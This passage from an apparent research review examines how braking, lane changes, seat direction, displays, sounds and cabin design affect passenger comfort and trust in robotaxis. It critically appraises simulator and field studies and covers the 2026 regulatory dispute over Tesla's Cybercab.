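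The order of the runs could also have contributed. Everyone began with the two runs without a pedestrian, and the pedestrian then appeared unannounced. Before the last four runs, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant afterwards thought the dynamic style had become more aggressive and was surprised to learn that the run was identical to an earlier one. The warning alone seems to have changed how that person experienced the same movement.

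The comparison between the two styles is less informative about abruptness itself because the dynamic car also had a shorter time to collision as it approached the pedestrian, consistent with the table above. The greater discomfort it caused could come from stronger braking, a later approach or both.

Comfort generally rose again once the car had stopped. Some participants said that seeing the calm car brake in good time for the pedestrian had increased their trust. This is evidence that encountering a hazard can reassure passengers if the car handles it well, but it comes from remarks rather than a measurement. The researchers gave a trust questionnaire only before and after the whole session, so they couldn't isolate the effect of any one driving style.

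### When abrupt braking looks like a mistake

Even when the hazard is real, sudden braking may mean that the car detected it too late. But a car can brake just as hard when it responds promptly to something unpredictable, so passengers probably judge the braking by what they could see beforehand, and for how long.

Carlowitz and colleagues tested three rates of deceleration at pedestrian crossings and junctions in 2024. According to Peng and colleagues' summary in their paper on the Delft interviews, people were more comfortable with gentler braking, but they found harder braking acceptable when they understood that the vehicle was giving way to pedestrians who had appeared unexpectedly. This suggests that people can accept a hard stop when they see a good enough reason for it. An explanation alone may not make late braking acceptable, however, because it could also confirm that the car reacted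 late.

In the interviews, participants compared the van to a distracted human driver when it occasionally responded late to traffic lights. A human was in fact driving it. Some participants were also confused when it gave way to pedestrians who did not have priority. Participants praised it for slowing down early for larger vehicles and for anticipating that pedestrians were about to cross. One man said that the large distance it kept from cars in front "makes me trust it more than I would if it was a driver".

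Passengers may feel uncomfortable when a car stops for the right reason but seems to do so late. In two of the journeys in Su and Jia's simulator, the car was turning at a junction and correctly stopped for a pedestrian, yet discomfort rose sharply for about two seconds. They suspect participants thought the car had responded too late. Discomfort also rose when the car was going straight ahead at a junction but stopped to let an oncoming vehicle turn across its path, probably because it stopped at all. Su and Jia picked these episodes out of longer journeys and did not systematically vary the timing or the right of way, so their explanations, though reasonable, are guesses.

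Surprise would also explain why the same deceleration can seem acceptable at a red light and alarming on an empty road. At a red light, the passenger can predict where the car will stop, and it brakes as expected. When the car brakes unnecessarily, the passenger sees no hazard and can't estimate how hard it will brake or when it will finish. None of these experiments compared braking for a real hazard with identical braking for no visible reason, which would be the most direct way to measure how much passengers penalise a car for apparent mistakes.

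### Lane changes and merging

Lane changes depend more than braking does on traffic the passenger may not be able to see, as with the lane changes to the right in Su and Jia's simulator. Passengers also have to guess whether another driver will make room.

Su and Jia examined two occasions when the simulated car was joining a motorway. On one, it swerved and accelerated to get ahead of a car that was trying to cut in front of it. On the other, it gave way to a car already on the motorway. Discomfort rose considerably both times, although the first response was assertive and the second was cautious. Giving way therefore doesn't remove the discomfort of a conflict that has already developed. A planner might do better to adjust the car's speed sooner, so that neither vehicle has to react sharply.

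Passengers seem to like lane changes that begin early. Su and Jia cite an experiment by Strauch and colleagues in which people preferred the car to start overtaking when it was further behind the slower vehicle. This fits Bellem and colleagues' results on lane changes. Many of the Delft passengers wanted gradual and smooth lane changes. A car can satisfy both preferences by starting to move early and crossing into the next lane slowly. A slow lane change that starts late, however, leaves the car close to the vehicle in front for longer.

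In He and colleagues' online study, clips centred on a merging vehicle's sideways movement worried people for longer than clips centred on a merge followed by hard braking, even when the peak risk ratings were similar. Among clips with a peak rating of about 4 out of 10, the average risk rating over the whole clip was 3.3 for sideways movement and 2.0 for hard braking, which produced only a short peak.

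An experiment on overtaking provides weak evidence that passengers feel less safe when there is more jerk. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets to share the steering with an automated system on a two-lane rural road. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h. In each automated run, the system steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the person had to intervene to avoid a crash. Participants tended to report feeling less safe after runs with more jerk, and an increase of one standard deviation in jerk was associated with a safety rating 0.22 units lower on the study's regression scale.

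This result does not reliably show how jerk affects passengers. George and colleagues had not predicted the relationship, and they describe the analysis that found it as exploratory. They compared seven ratings with nine measures of driving, for 63 possible relationships, and did not correct for the number of tests. Even if none of the relationships were real, about three would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance. Participants also sat in a stationary simulator, so they did not physically feel the jerk. They partly caused it, because a sharp swerve away from the motorcycle would add jerk to the run. A frightening near-collision could therefore have produced both the jerk and the low safety rating.

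The same analysis did not find a relationship between jerk and trust. People seemed to feel safer in runs where the car spent longer in the opposite lane while overtaking, possibly because the manoeuvres were less hurried, but again the participants had some control over the timing.

### Losing and regaining trust

Trust can fall and recover within a single session. Van Elburg and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Park and Nojoumian took participants through five scenarios in a self-driving car, designed to establish, increase, reduce, disturb and rebuild trust. Participants' ratings and recorded brain activity both changed substantially between the phases. This supports the view that good driving after a bad event can restore some trust. It doesn't show how long the recovery lasts, or whether people would choose to ride again after the bad event if the experiment ended there.

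Uneventful rides also affect trust. In Delft, some passengers felt uneasy at first because the ride was new to them, and many relaxed as they watched the van deal with traffic. Several still wanted to see it handle a more difficult or unexpected situation before they would be fully convinced. A smooth trip had shown them little about what the van would do in an emergency. This may be why timely braking for a pedestrian impressed some of van Elburg and colleagues' participants, because it showed them that the car could respond to something important.

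A person's general trust in automation seems to change less easily than their reaction to a single event. Bhalla and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire before and after two simulated drives of 11 to 12 minutes each. The drives included events meant to affect trust, such as a truck overtaking unexpectedly, wildlife crossing the road and a ball rolling in front of the car. On a five-point scale, participants' general tendency to trust automation averaged 3.24 before the drives and 3.37 after, which was not a significant change. A passenger could lose confidence in how the car handles trucks without changing their view of automation, so a designer using both this questionnaire and ratings of individual events would need to decide which kind of trust matters.

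People's actions may also differ from what they report. Van Elburg and colleagues gave every participant a large red emergency-stop button. Nobody pressed it or mentioned wanting to, even when the dynamic car was approaching the pedestrian. Participants knew that they were in a simulator, so they might not have stayed calm on a road. But in the simulator, a large drop on the comfort knob did not indicate a wish to end the ride.

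George and colleagues could observe interventions more directly because their participants had to steer. The number of times people took over was not clearly related to any of their ratings, including safety and trust. The setting again matters, because the researchers had told participants that the automation might cause a collision, and it repeatedly put the car on course for one. People may take over from a car they generally trust because it is plainly about to hit something. The number of interventions would then measure how often the car made mistakes rather than how much its driver trusted it.

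### Cautious, human-like or familiar driving

Most passengers seem to prefer fairly cautious driving, but no single style suits everyone on every road. Researchers also use "cautious" to describe different behaviour. Passengers who liked the careful driving in Delft could easily dislike the "gentle" style in Su and Jia's simulator, which included quick lane changes.

The most detailed comparison comes from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Peng, Wei and colleagues analysed ratings from 24 people aged 20 to 49, who rode along a six-mile copy of a real British road. They sat in a Jaguar cab on a moving platform and experienced three driving styles:

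- The "defensive" and "aggressive" styles were recordings of two human drivers, whom the researchers had chosen as typical of more cautious and faster driving.
- The third style came from software trained on the driving of ten other people. It kept close to the centre of the lane and looked only one second ahead, which could make it feel jerky.

Participants rated comfort from −5 to +5 on 24 sections of road. In separate rides, they rated naturalness, meaning how close the driving style was to their own. They also drove the route themselves.

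According to the later Delft paper, the original 2022 analysis of this experiment found that the defensive human style was more comfortable than the aggressive and machine-like styles. People prone to taking risks were a partial exception to the idea that familiar driving is best, because the style that felt natural to them was not always the most comfortable. People who enjoy taking bends quickly may want a gentler ride when they are not in control.

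In the newer analysis, sideways motion affected comfort most. Comfort ratings were 0.93 points lower when a section's highest lateral acceleration was one standard deviation greater, after the researchers adjusted for other features of the motion. Rapid changes in the car's rate of turning also lowered comfort. Forward acceleration and braking made no clear difference, but the road had many bends and no pedestrians, other moving cars or sudden stops. The result is therefore good evidence about bends, but it can't show that braking is unimportant in traffic.

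Higher longitudinal jerk went with greater comfort, as in the earlier Delft experiment with single pulses, but the Leeds data don't strongly support that result. The learned driving software sometimes commanded accelerations too large for the simulator to reproduce, up to about 10 m/s² in braking, so the researchers had to filter the data before calculating jerk. The calculated jerk may therefore differ from what people felt. All the motion measures together explained only 11% of the variation in comfort. The share explained rose to 47% when the analysis also accounted for the individual rater and the driving style.

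The Leeds researchers then tested whether people prefer a car that drives as they do. At matching points along each section of road, they compared a measure such as speed in the automated ride with the same measure when the participant was driving. They squared the differences, added them together and took the square root:

difference between styles = √[Σ (*A*<sub>i</sub> − *B*<sub>i</sub>)²]

Participants were more comfortable when the car's speed, longitudinal jerk and direction were closer to those of their own driving. However, they were also more comfortable when its lateral jerk differed more from theirs, possibly because people want a car to steer more smoothly than they do. The calculation can't confirm this explanation because it squares the differences, so a car that drives 10 km/h slower than the participant gets the same score as one that drives 10 km/h faster.

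In a 2018 simulator study by Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar driving style, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred an unfamiliar style that was faster than their own. One explanation is that some older people drive more slowly than they would like because they need more time to react. As passengers, they don't have to react, so they no longer have that reason to go slowly.

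The passengers in Delft, who were all over 60, mostly approved of a smooth and cautious ride. One considered it over-cautious, while another wanted the van to anticipate more and go a little slower. A third thought it took more risks than he was used to and wondered if that was because of his age. These answers don't contradict the 2018 result, because the Delft passengers experienced only one style, and the van could have been both cautious and faster than some of them would have driven. But the two studies together are a reason not to assume that every older passenger wants the slowest setting.

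Preferences also depend on the trip. One woman in Delft said relaxed driving would suit a holiday, but she would want to hurry if she were late for an appointment. In Su and Jia's experiment, participants reported mild but persistent discomfort when the car travelled at 55 mph (89 km/h) on the motorway, although it was moving normally. Discomfort was somewhat less likely on rural roads than in the city, perhaps because the car made fewer uncomfortable manoeuvres there. In Leeds, Peng and colleagues found that neither the speed limit nor the sharpness of the bends significantly improved the predictions of their main analysis. The road may matter mainly because of the movements it requires and the traffic on it.

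Drivers often cut across the inside of a curve, and the Leeds researchers suggest that their participants liked cars that did the same. But in a 2025 study by Haselberger and colleagues, described in the Delft paper, people preferred less pronounced curve-cutting, lower acceleration and a more obvious response to oncoming traffic. Cutting a corner reduces the sideways push and has no visible drawback on an empty simulated road, but it brings the passenger closer to a collision when a car is coming the other way.

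Similarly, in a stationary simulator, Peintner and colleagues found that whether participants preferred defensive or aggressive driving around a pedestrian depended on how the pedestrian crossed. A setting that lets passengers choose "gentle" or "sporty" for an entire journey could therefore be too crude. People may want a car to move briskly on an open road but still leave a large gap when someone steps into the road.

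### Measuring discomfort during a ride

Researchers most often ask people how they feel. A questionnaire after the ride is easy to use, but people have to remember the journey and may interpret a question in an unexpected way. In a study by Bhalla and colleagues, for example, participants rated themselves as significantly less familiar with automated driving after two automated drives in the simulator than before. The researchers suspect that participants changed their minds about what counted as a "similar" system.

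Knobs, levers and buttons record discomfort as it happens, but people use them imprecisely. *Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Su, Brooks and Jia, 2023) tested how consistently ten people could rate the same ride. Participants sat in a stationary seat and watched 27 driving videos, each about 30 seconds long, two times. After each video, they pressed a button, using more force to show greater discomfort, and then chose a number from 1 to 7 on a phone.

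Su and colleagues measured repeatability by dividing the lower of a person's two ratings by the higher, so identical ratings scored 1. The button averaged 0.74 and the phone scale 0.82. When they grouped the ratings into three levels of discomfort, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.92. A button may therefore be good enough to distinguish low, medium and high discomfort, but not to detect small changes.

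This test has two weaknesses. Because it divides the lower rating by the higher one, a one-point difference lowers the score more at the comfortable end of the scale. A change from 1 to 2 scores 0.5, while a change from 6 to 7 scores 0.86. Participants also used the button only after each video had finished, although its main advantage is that it works during the ride. The experiment shows that people struggle to repeat the same pressure, but it didn't test how well they can report discomfort moment by moment.

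Facial expressions failed much more clearly. Van Elburg and colleagues filmed participants during the most uncomfortable condition, with the dynamic style and the crossing pedestrian, and used software to classify their expressions. Of the 24 people whose recordings they could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression and made up only 0.19% of the total emotion score.

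The researchers checked the videos and found that the software's labels matched the expressions they could see, so it was not simply missing obvious fear. Some participants wore large eye-tracking glasses or looked down, and all knew the danger was simulated, so their faces might reveal more on a real road. But a smile of relief after a frightening stop would still be hard for a computer to interpret. In an earlier simulator experiment that van Elburg and colleagues cite, Wintersberger and colleagues classified 31,180 images of passengers in critical driving situations. About 94% were neutral, 4% were happy and none showed fear.

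Facial reactions were even less reliable when the event was repeated. Only one participant showed the same reaction with the same strength the second time. Ratings on the comfort knob were much more consistent between the two runs. Facial reactions may mainly reflect surprise, whereas people can still report that a familiar manoeuvre is unpleasant.

Skin conductance did better, although not as well as van Elburg and colleagues' conclusion implies. It measures how easily a small electric current passes through the skin, which changes as the sweat glands respond to stress. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the position of the comfort knob from this signal, from the car's acceleration, or from both:

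| Information used | Average error on the 0–10 scale | Predictions close enough to count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |

Adding skin conductance to acceleration raised the share of correct predictions by about two percentage points but slightly increased the average error. The network's predictions relied mostly on the car's movements. These were the same for everyone, so the training data included the movements from the test journeys, and acceleration would probably be a weaker predictor in a new situation. Skin conductance varied between people, so it could help detect when one passenger is more worried than another. However, the skin-conductance results in a 2020 study by Beggiato and colleagues were inconclusive and depended on where the researchers placed the electrodes.

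In the simulator data that He and colleagues used, pupils widened about 0.4 seconds before the estimated rise in perceived risk, while heart rate changed about 2.5 seconds after it. Pupil size followed the general trend of perceived risk fairly well, but the match was statistically significant in only four of the nine events. The size of the pupil or heart rate response did not reliably indicate how much risk people perceived. Beggiato and colleagues found that physiological signals could be used to detect moderately or highly uncomfortable events, such as closely approaching another vehicle from behind, but not discomfort that developed slowly and lasted a long time.

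Van Elburg and colleagues note that skin conductance, heart activity and pupil size respond in similar ways to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental effort. A robotaxi with sensors for these signals could detect that a passenger was stressed, but braking more gently would help only if the driving was the cause.

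## How do seats, screens and cabin layout change the ride?

Passengers who are reading or facing backwards may feel sick or uneasy because they can't see braking and bends coming, as they could if they faced forwards and watched the road. Some robotaxi companies show passengers the car's planned path on a screen, but a test in a commercial driverless service found no clear benefit. Sounds and vibrations look more promising, though the evidence comes mostly from controlled experiments.

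### Why passengers get motion sick

The usual explanation for motion sickness is a conflict between the motion a person senses and the motion they expect. When a car brakes for a red light, a passenger watching the road expects it to slow down, then sees and feels it slowing. A passenger reading a book feels the same braking without warning, while the page looks still.

Drivers rarely get sick in this way. In *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, Xie, Wang and He attribute this to drivers being better able to anticipate what the car will do next. HMI stands for human-machine interface, which in their study was a screen. They also cite research linking worse symptoms to reading and watching videos in a car, activities that self-driving cars are supposed to free people to do.

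Predictions of how common motion sickness will be in automated vehicles vary. Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold, in *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, cite a 2016 suggestion by Diels and colleagues that half to three-quarters of people might feel sick if they read or do something similar in one. They also cite Sivak and Schoettle, who argued in 2015 that sickness could become less frequent and less severe if these vehicles ride more smoothly than conventional ones. Both could be right, because what passengers do and how the car moves can each affect sickness.

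Keeping acceleration and jerk low isn't enough to prevent sickness, however. For motion sickness, ISO 2631 covers frequencies from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, or movements that repeat every two to ten seconds. A car in slow traffic might repeatedly speed up for three seconds and slow down for three seconds, with its acceleration following a sine wave that peaks at 1 m/s². Its speed would vary by only about 7 km/h, and its braking would be half as strong as in a firm but normal stop. But the cycle would repeat every six seconds (0.17 Hz), so passengers would go through it 300 times in half an hour, while a count of hard braking would be zero. The planner could avoid much of this motion by leaving a larger gap and holding a steadier speed, instead of copying every change in the speed of the car ahead.

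Researchers measure this kind of exposure with the motion sickness dose value. They weight the recorded acceleration by frequency, so that the motion most likely to cause sickness counts most. They then accumulate it over the ride, so the dose keeps growing as long as the motion continues, unlike the r.m.s. average in the ISO comfort method.

The dose describes only the car's motion, so two people sitting side by side receive practically the same dose, even if one is looking at the horizon and the other is answering emails. It is useful for comparing routes or driving styles, but it can't show whether a different cabin would help. Paddeu and colleagues describe a 2019 review by Iskander and colleagues that lists several influences besides changes in speed and direction, including vertical vibration, cabin temperature, and whether passengers can see the vehicle's motion from where they sit.

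### Facing backwards

Some shuttles and robotaxis have seats that face each other, so when the vehicle is full, half the passengers travel backwards. If they look out of the window, the motion they see matches the motion they feel. But they see only the road behind them, so a bend or a red light still comes as a surprise.

Paddeu and colleagues tested how this affects trust and comfort in a four-seat automated shuttle on a disused airfield in England. Their 55 participants rode in pairs of strangers, with a safety steward and a researcher in the other two seats. Each person made four trips, facing forwards and backwards at maximum speeds of 8 and 16 km/h. After each trip they rated their trust in the vehicle from 0 to 10, with these average results:

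| Maximum speed | Facing forwards | Facing backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h | 8.74 | 8.60 |
| 16 km/h | 8.34 | 6.72 |

Seat direction and speed both had statistically significant effects on trust, but most of the difference came from facing backwards at the higher speed. Facing backwards lowered trust by 0.14 points at 8 km/h and by 1.62 points at 16 km/h, which is no faster than brisk cycling. Not seeing the way ahead apparently matters more when the vehicle is going faster. Some participants noticed that the shuttle had no seat belts, which may have added to their unease at 16 km/h.

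Lower trust didn't necessarily mean people wanted to go slower. Many participants said they preferred 16 km/h, and some called the slower trips "boring".

Comfort ratings, by contrast, did not differ significantly between the four combinations. The averages ranged only from 6.35 to 6.60 out of 10, and the lowest was for facing forwards at 16 km/h. Paddeu and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that travelling backwards reduced comfort, which their results don't support. The experiment could still have missed a real effect, because each comfort score was the average of six ratings, and three of those were for noise, temperature and personal space, which have little to do with which way a person faces.

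Two sources of discomfort would have remained even if the planner had driven the shuttle more gently. The team kept the air conditioning off to save the battery, and ratings of temperature fell by 0.7 points between the first and last trips, the largest change among the six ratings. Participants also complained about a warning sound that the shuttle had to make as it moved.

The nausea results are harder to interpret. Seat direction had no significant effect on its own, only in combination with speed. At 8 km/h, people rated their nausea at 0.84 out of 10 facing backwards and 0.28 facing forwards. Participants also reported more nausea before the rides (1.40) than after them (0.55), perhaps because of the journey to the airfield or nerves about the experiment. Paddeu and colleagues cite supporting interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which shuttle riders in Berlin described sitting backwards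 as less comfortable. But the airfield shuttle was too slow to show how much sickness rear-facing seats would cause in ordinary traffic.

Facing backwards has one physical advantage, which is better support during braking. When a car brakes at 4 m/s², slowing a 70 kg passenger takes a force of 280 newtons, about the weight of 29 kg. The backrest supplies this force to someone facing backwards and spreads it across the whole back, while someone facing forwards relies on the belt, friction with the seat and their own legs. When the car pulls away, the forward-facing passenger gets the support of the backrest instead, but a car's hardest braking is usually stronger than its hardest acceleration.

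In the Delft simulator, people tolerated slightly stronger pushes forwards than backwards. A rear-facing passenger feels braking as a forward push from the backrest, which suggests that facing backwards may make braking slightly more comfortable, though losing the view could easily outweigh this. With face-to-face seating, a sudden stop pushes rear-facing passengers into their seats while forward-facing passengers move towards them, so the forward-facing passengers' belts also protect the people opposite.

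### Screens that show the planned path

Pony.ai and WeRide, two Chinese robotaxi companies, already show passengers the car's planned path. This could make the car's decisions easier to understand and warn passengers of the next turn. Xie and colleagues tested both ideas in a commercial driverless robotaxi service in Guangzhou.

The researchers recruited 16 people aged 18 to 32 who had never ridden in a self-driving car and were more prone to motion sickness than average. Each person made the same 15 km trip twice, at least three days apart, while watching documentaries in the second row. To keep them watching, part of their pay depended on answering questions about the films. On one trip they could also see an animation of the planned path and the surrounding traffic, and on the other the researchers covered it. Once a minute, a tone prompted them to rate their sickness from 0 (no problems)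 to 10 (vomiting).

The display did not significantly change trust, sickness, or how predictable people found the car. The amount of sickness-inducing motion also did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so rougher trips with the display probably didn't hide a benefit.

The display may still have a small benefit, because by Xie and colleagues' own calculation, the study was large enough to detect only large effects. Participants filled in a symptom questionnaire before and after each trip, and their scores rose by a median of 6.9% of the maximum with the display covered and 2.1% with it visible. With only 16 people, even a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.4), and the minute-by-minute ratings did not show a clear difference (p = 0.9). Xie and colleagues also observe that stomach symptoms increased significantly only when the display was covered, but this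 is weak support for the display because the direct comparison between the two conditions was not significant.

They suggest several reasons for the result. The path appeared at the edge of the screen, where someone absorbed in a documentary might not look. It showed where the car was going but not how hard it would brake, and it didn't explain the car's decisions. They conclude that such a display may be optional for trust. That seems fair for passengers who are busy with something else on an uneventful trip, but the study can't show how much a display would help someone who looks up after an unexplained stop.

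Riding in the car made more difference than the screen did. Trust rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale during the first trip, and most of that gain remained when participants returned at least three days later. Trust did not rise significantly on the second trip. Participants also rated the car 1.46 points more predictable after a trip than before, whether or not they could see the screen.

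Trust also rose in the shuttle experiment, from 6.8 before the session to 7.8 after, and it rose most among people who drove a car every day. Neither experiment had a comparison group that answered the questionnaires without riding, so some of the increase could come from answering the same questions again.

### Sounds and vibrations

A passenger watching a film can still hear a tone or feel the seat vibrate. Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which sounds (Maculewicz and colleagues, 2021) and vibrations (Li and Chen, 2022) reduced motion sickness by warning people of upcoming movements. In another experiment they cite (Kehl and colleagues, 2024), vibrations helped car passengers in stop-and-go driving. They also cite their own 2023 review as evidence that visual warnings generally reduce sickness less than sounds or touch.

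These warnings may work less well on real roads. According to Xie and colleagues, researchers in previous field experiments planned each manoeuvre in advance, so a cue such as a strip of lights could always correctly signal a lane change one to three seconds ahead. In real traffic, a self-driving car revises its path as conditions change. If it signals a lane change and then abandons it because another car speeds up, passengers have prepared for a movement that doesn't come. Waiting until the plan is certain would reduce such mistakes but give passengers less time to prepare. Warnings should therefore work best for movements the car can predict well, such as stopping at a red light or taking a bend, and worst for emergency braking.

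*Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle "Intentions"* (Basantis, 2019) compared sounds with screens on a test track in Virginia. The 37 participants, aged 25 to 38, sat in the back of a Cadillac with nobody in the driver's seat. They believed the car was detecting and responding to its surroundings, but it was following a programmed route. A safety driver in the front passenger seat pretended to be another participant and could brake if necessary.

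Eight people heard tones when the car started, stopped, sped up, slowed down or detected a hazard. Another eight saw the planned path and nearby objects on a screen, six had both the tones and the screen, and the rest had neither. People who had only the tones reported significantly more comfort, trust and safety than people who had only the screen. The screen-only group also gave lower ratings than people who had neither.

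This result is weaker than it looks because Basantis treated every rating as independent, although each person gave several. One nervous participant could therefore lower a group's average with several low ratings. In a second analysis that accounted for repeated ratings from the same person, only the type of driving scenario had a significant effect.

Changes in individuals' trust point in the same direction but are also inconclusive. Everyone took their first ride without sounds or a screen. By the fifth ride, trust had risen for five of the eight people who heard sounds and for one of the eight who had only the screen. If neither the sounds nor the screen affected trust, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

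Participants' comments suggest why a screen might do harm. The car didn't always stay within its lane, and the animation didn't always match what was outside. Eight comments from the screen-only group mentioned inaccurate information, compared with one from the sound-only group. One person found it "a bit alarming" that the screen misrepresented a waiting passenger. Passengers can compare a picture of the road with the real one, so its errors are easier to notice than a slightly late tone.

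Basantis also suggests that the screen drew attention to poor driving. The screen-only group made eight complaints about how the car drove and the group with both screen and sounds made ten, while the sound-only group made none. But the prototype had steering failures and occasional surges in speed, so it may also have driven worse for some groups than for others.

People who heard only the sounds rated the system highly for how clearly it communicated the car's planned path, even though no sound indicated which way the car would turn. They probably liked the sounds and rated everything about them generously, which is a reason to be careful with questionnaires that ask passengers how well a display works.

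Many participants wanted something simpler than either system. People who had no display made 20 comments asking for more information, and 12 of these mentioned turn signals. One of the older passengers in Delft also missed the sound of the indicator. An indicator click before a turn would be cheap to add, and passengers would already know what it meant.

A briefing before the ride may help too. Basantis's team told seven people that the car wouldn't follow the lane lines exactly, that the steering wheel would make a noise and that they were on a closed research track. These seven reported significantly more comfort, trust and safety than eight others who weren't briefed. However, the team ran the briefed group earlier in the project, and the reminder about the closed track may explain most of the difference. Still, warning people about harmless quirks seems sensible, because otherwise they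 have to decide whether each one is a fault.

### Stop buttons, belts and handles

A stop button gives passengers some control over the ride, but they may not use it in an emergency. At the end of each session on the Virginia track, the Cadillac drove at about 10 mph (16 km/h) towards an inflatable pedestrian on a crossing and did not stop. The two passengers in the back had a button that would bring the car to a gradual halt, and the researchers had told them to press it if they felt uncomfortable or thought the car was malfunctioning. Only one of the 37 passengers pressed it, explaining, "I hit the button to try and save him".

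Of the 17 participants with available video, more than half showed no reaction in the 20 seconds before the impact, while some laughed nervously or looked back and forth between the screen and the road. Some said afterwards that they had thought the button was for emergencies inside the car. Others may have worked out that the pedestrian was a dummy. Trust, comfort and perceived safety all fell sharply after the collision, so the participants were not indifferent to it.

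Nobody pressed the emergency button in van Elburg and colleagues' simulator either, although the car did stop in that experiment. Basantis reasonably concludes that automated vehicles should not depend on passengers to intervene when the system fails. A button could still make people feel more in control, but neither experiment compared rides with and without one. A button that triggers hard braking could also cause the kind of jolt it is meant to prevent, and a car that stops immediately may end up in a live traffic lane.

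There is less evidence on how seat belts affect comfort. Paddeu and colleagues limited their shuttle to 16 km/h because the passengers had no belts. They were unsure whether adding belts would reassure people or remind them of the danger. Most participants compared the trip to a bus journey, where few people expect a belt. In a robotaxi at normal road speeds, the main reason for belts is protection, whatever their effect on comfort.

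Hirshfeld's tests with standing passengers showed that holding on helps people keep their balance. Seated passengers need less help, but a handle could still steady them through a bend or as they get in and out. They can only brace for braking if they know it's coming, so a handle would probably be more useful in a cabin that also has a braking warning.

### Cabins without a steering wheel or pedals

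Waymo's modified Jaguar cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but passengers are not allowed to use them. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has built a vehicle with no manual controls and two benches that face each other. Tesla's Cybercab also has no manual controls, and its two seats face forward.

A passenger in the back of a Waymo can't take over the driving, so removing the steering wheel would mainly take away a source of information. Basantis suspects that people who had no display on the Virginia track could still tell what the car was doing from the turning wheel and the sound of the engine. A quiet electric car without a wheel gives passengers fewer such clues. However, participants complained about the noisy motor on the test car's wheel, so a designer would do better to replace the information than to keep the wheel.

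Removing the controls also creates a legal problem. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), many of which assume a human driver, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, having certified that they met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to its file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far the certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

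A week later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects the company to argue that rules for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself. One difficulty is the braking standard, which requires a foot control. Tesla replied by an extended deadline of 30 October, but outsiders can't judge its reasoning. According to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

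In a similar dispute, NHTSA reviewed Zoox's self-certification in 2022, then closed the case in 2025 and granted the company a temporary exemption (ABC News, *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles*, 2026). Zoox later petitioned for approval and received it in July 2026 (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026).

Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun work on eight sets of rule changes, including changes to the standards for brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards apply until it finishes. The dispute is about whether Tesla was entitled to certify the Cybercab, and it provides no evidence about how smoothly the car drives or how comfortable people feel inside it.

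### Older and disabled passengers

Much of the evidence on screens and sounds comes from young, healthy adults. No participant was over 32 in the Guangzhou study or over 38 on the Virginia track. Basantis also excluded people with mobility restrictions or a tendency to motion sickness, and required normal or corrected sight and hearing. Tones that suit this group may be useless to a passenger with severe hearing loss, and a passenger with poor eyesight may struggle to follow a small animation. Giving the same warning as a sound, a picture and a vibration would reach more people than perfecting any one of them.

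The shuttle experiment had a wider range of ages, with an average of 51 and about a quarter of participants aged 65 to 74. Paddeu and colleagues found no link between age and comfort, trust or nausea. This is mildly reassuring about older passengers, but only for slow trips with a steward on board.

For wheelchair users, the absence of a driver may matter more than the motion. Basantis notes that passengers with impaired mobility may rely on the driver to help them get in, to take payment or to make them feel secure. A robotaxi company would have to replace that help, for example with a ramp and a wheelchair fastening that the passenger can operate alone. The position of the fastening also determines which way the passenger faces. Someone who feels sick travelling backwards can often change seats in a half-empty shuttle, but a wheelchair user can move only if the vehicle has a second suitable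 space.

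## Does ride comfort decide whether people use robotaxis?

Ride comfort probably doesn't decide this by itself. Few of the people who avoid robotaxis have ever been in one. For people who do ride, comfort is one factor alongside price, waiting time, privacy and fear of crashes, and the available figures don't isolate its effect. A bad enough ride would presumably lose customers, but there is little evidence on how bad it would have to be.

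### Intentions, satisfaction and actual use

The claim that discomfort will hold back adoption could mean that people who expect an unpleasant ride won't try a robotaxi, or that people who have had an unpleasant ride won't use one again. These two claims need different evidence.

Surveys about whether people would use a robotaxi can cover a whole country, but most respondents have to imagine riding in one. Satisfaction surveys include only people who have taken a ride, so they miss everyone who refused to try. Receipts and card payments show whether customers return, but not why. Customers' choices between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi are more informative, provided the researcher knows the price and waiting time of each.

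The ideal study would compare how hard the car braked on each customer's first ride with whether that customer booked again. Robotaxi companies could run this study, but outside researchers usually have to rely on surveys and spending data, much of it from companies that sell such data.

### People who have never ridden

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% expected to feel uncomfortable in a driverless car, but only 5% had ever ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). People who had never ridden in one therefore account for at least 66 of the 71 percentage points.

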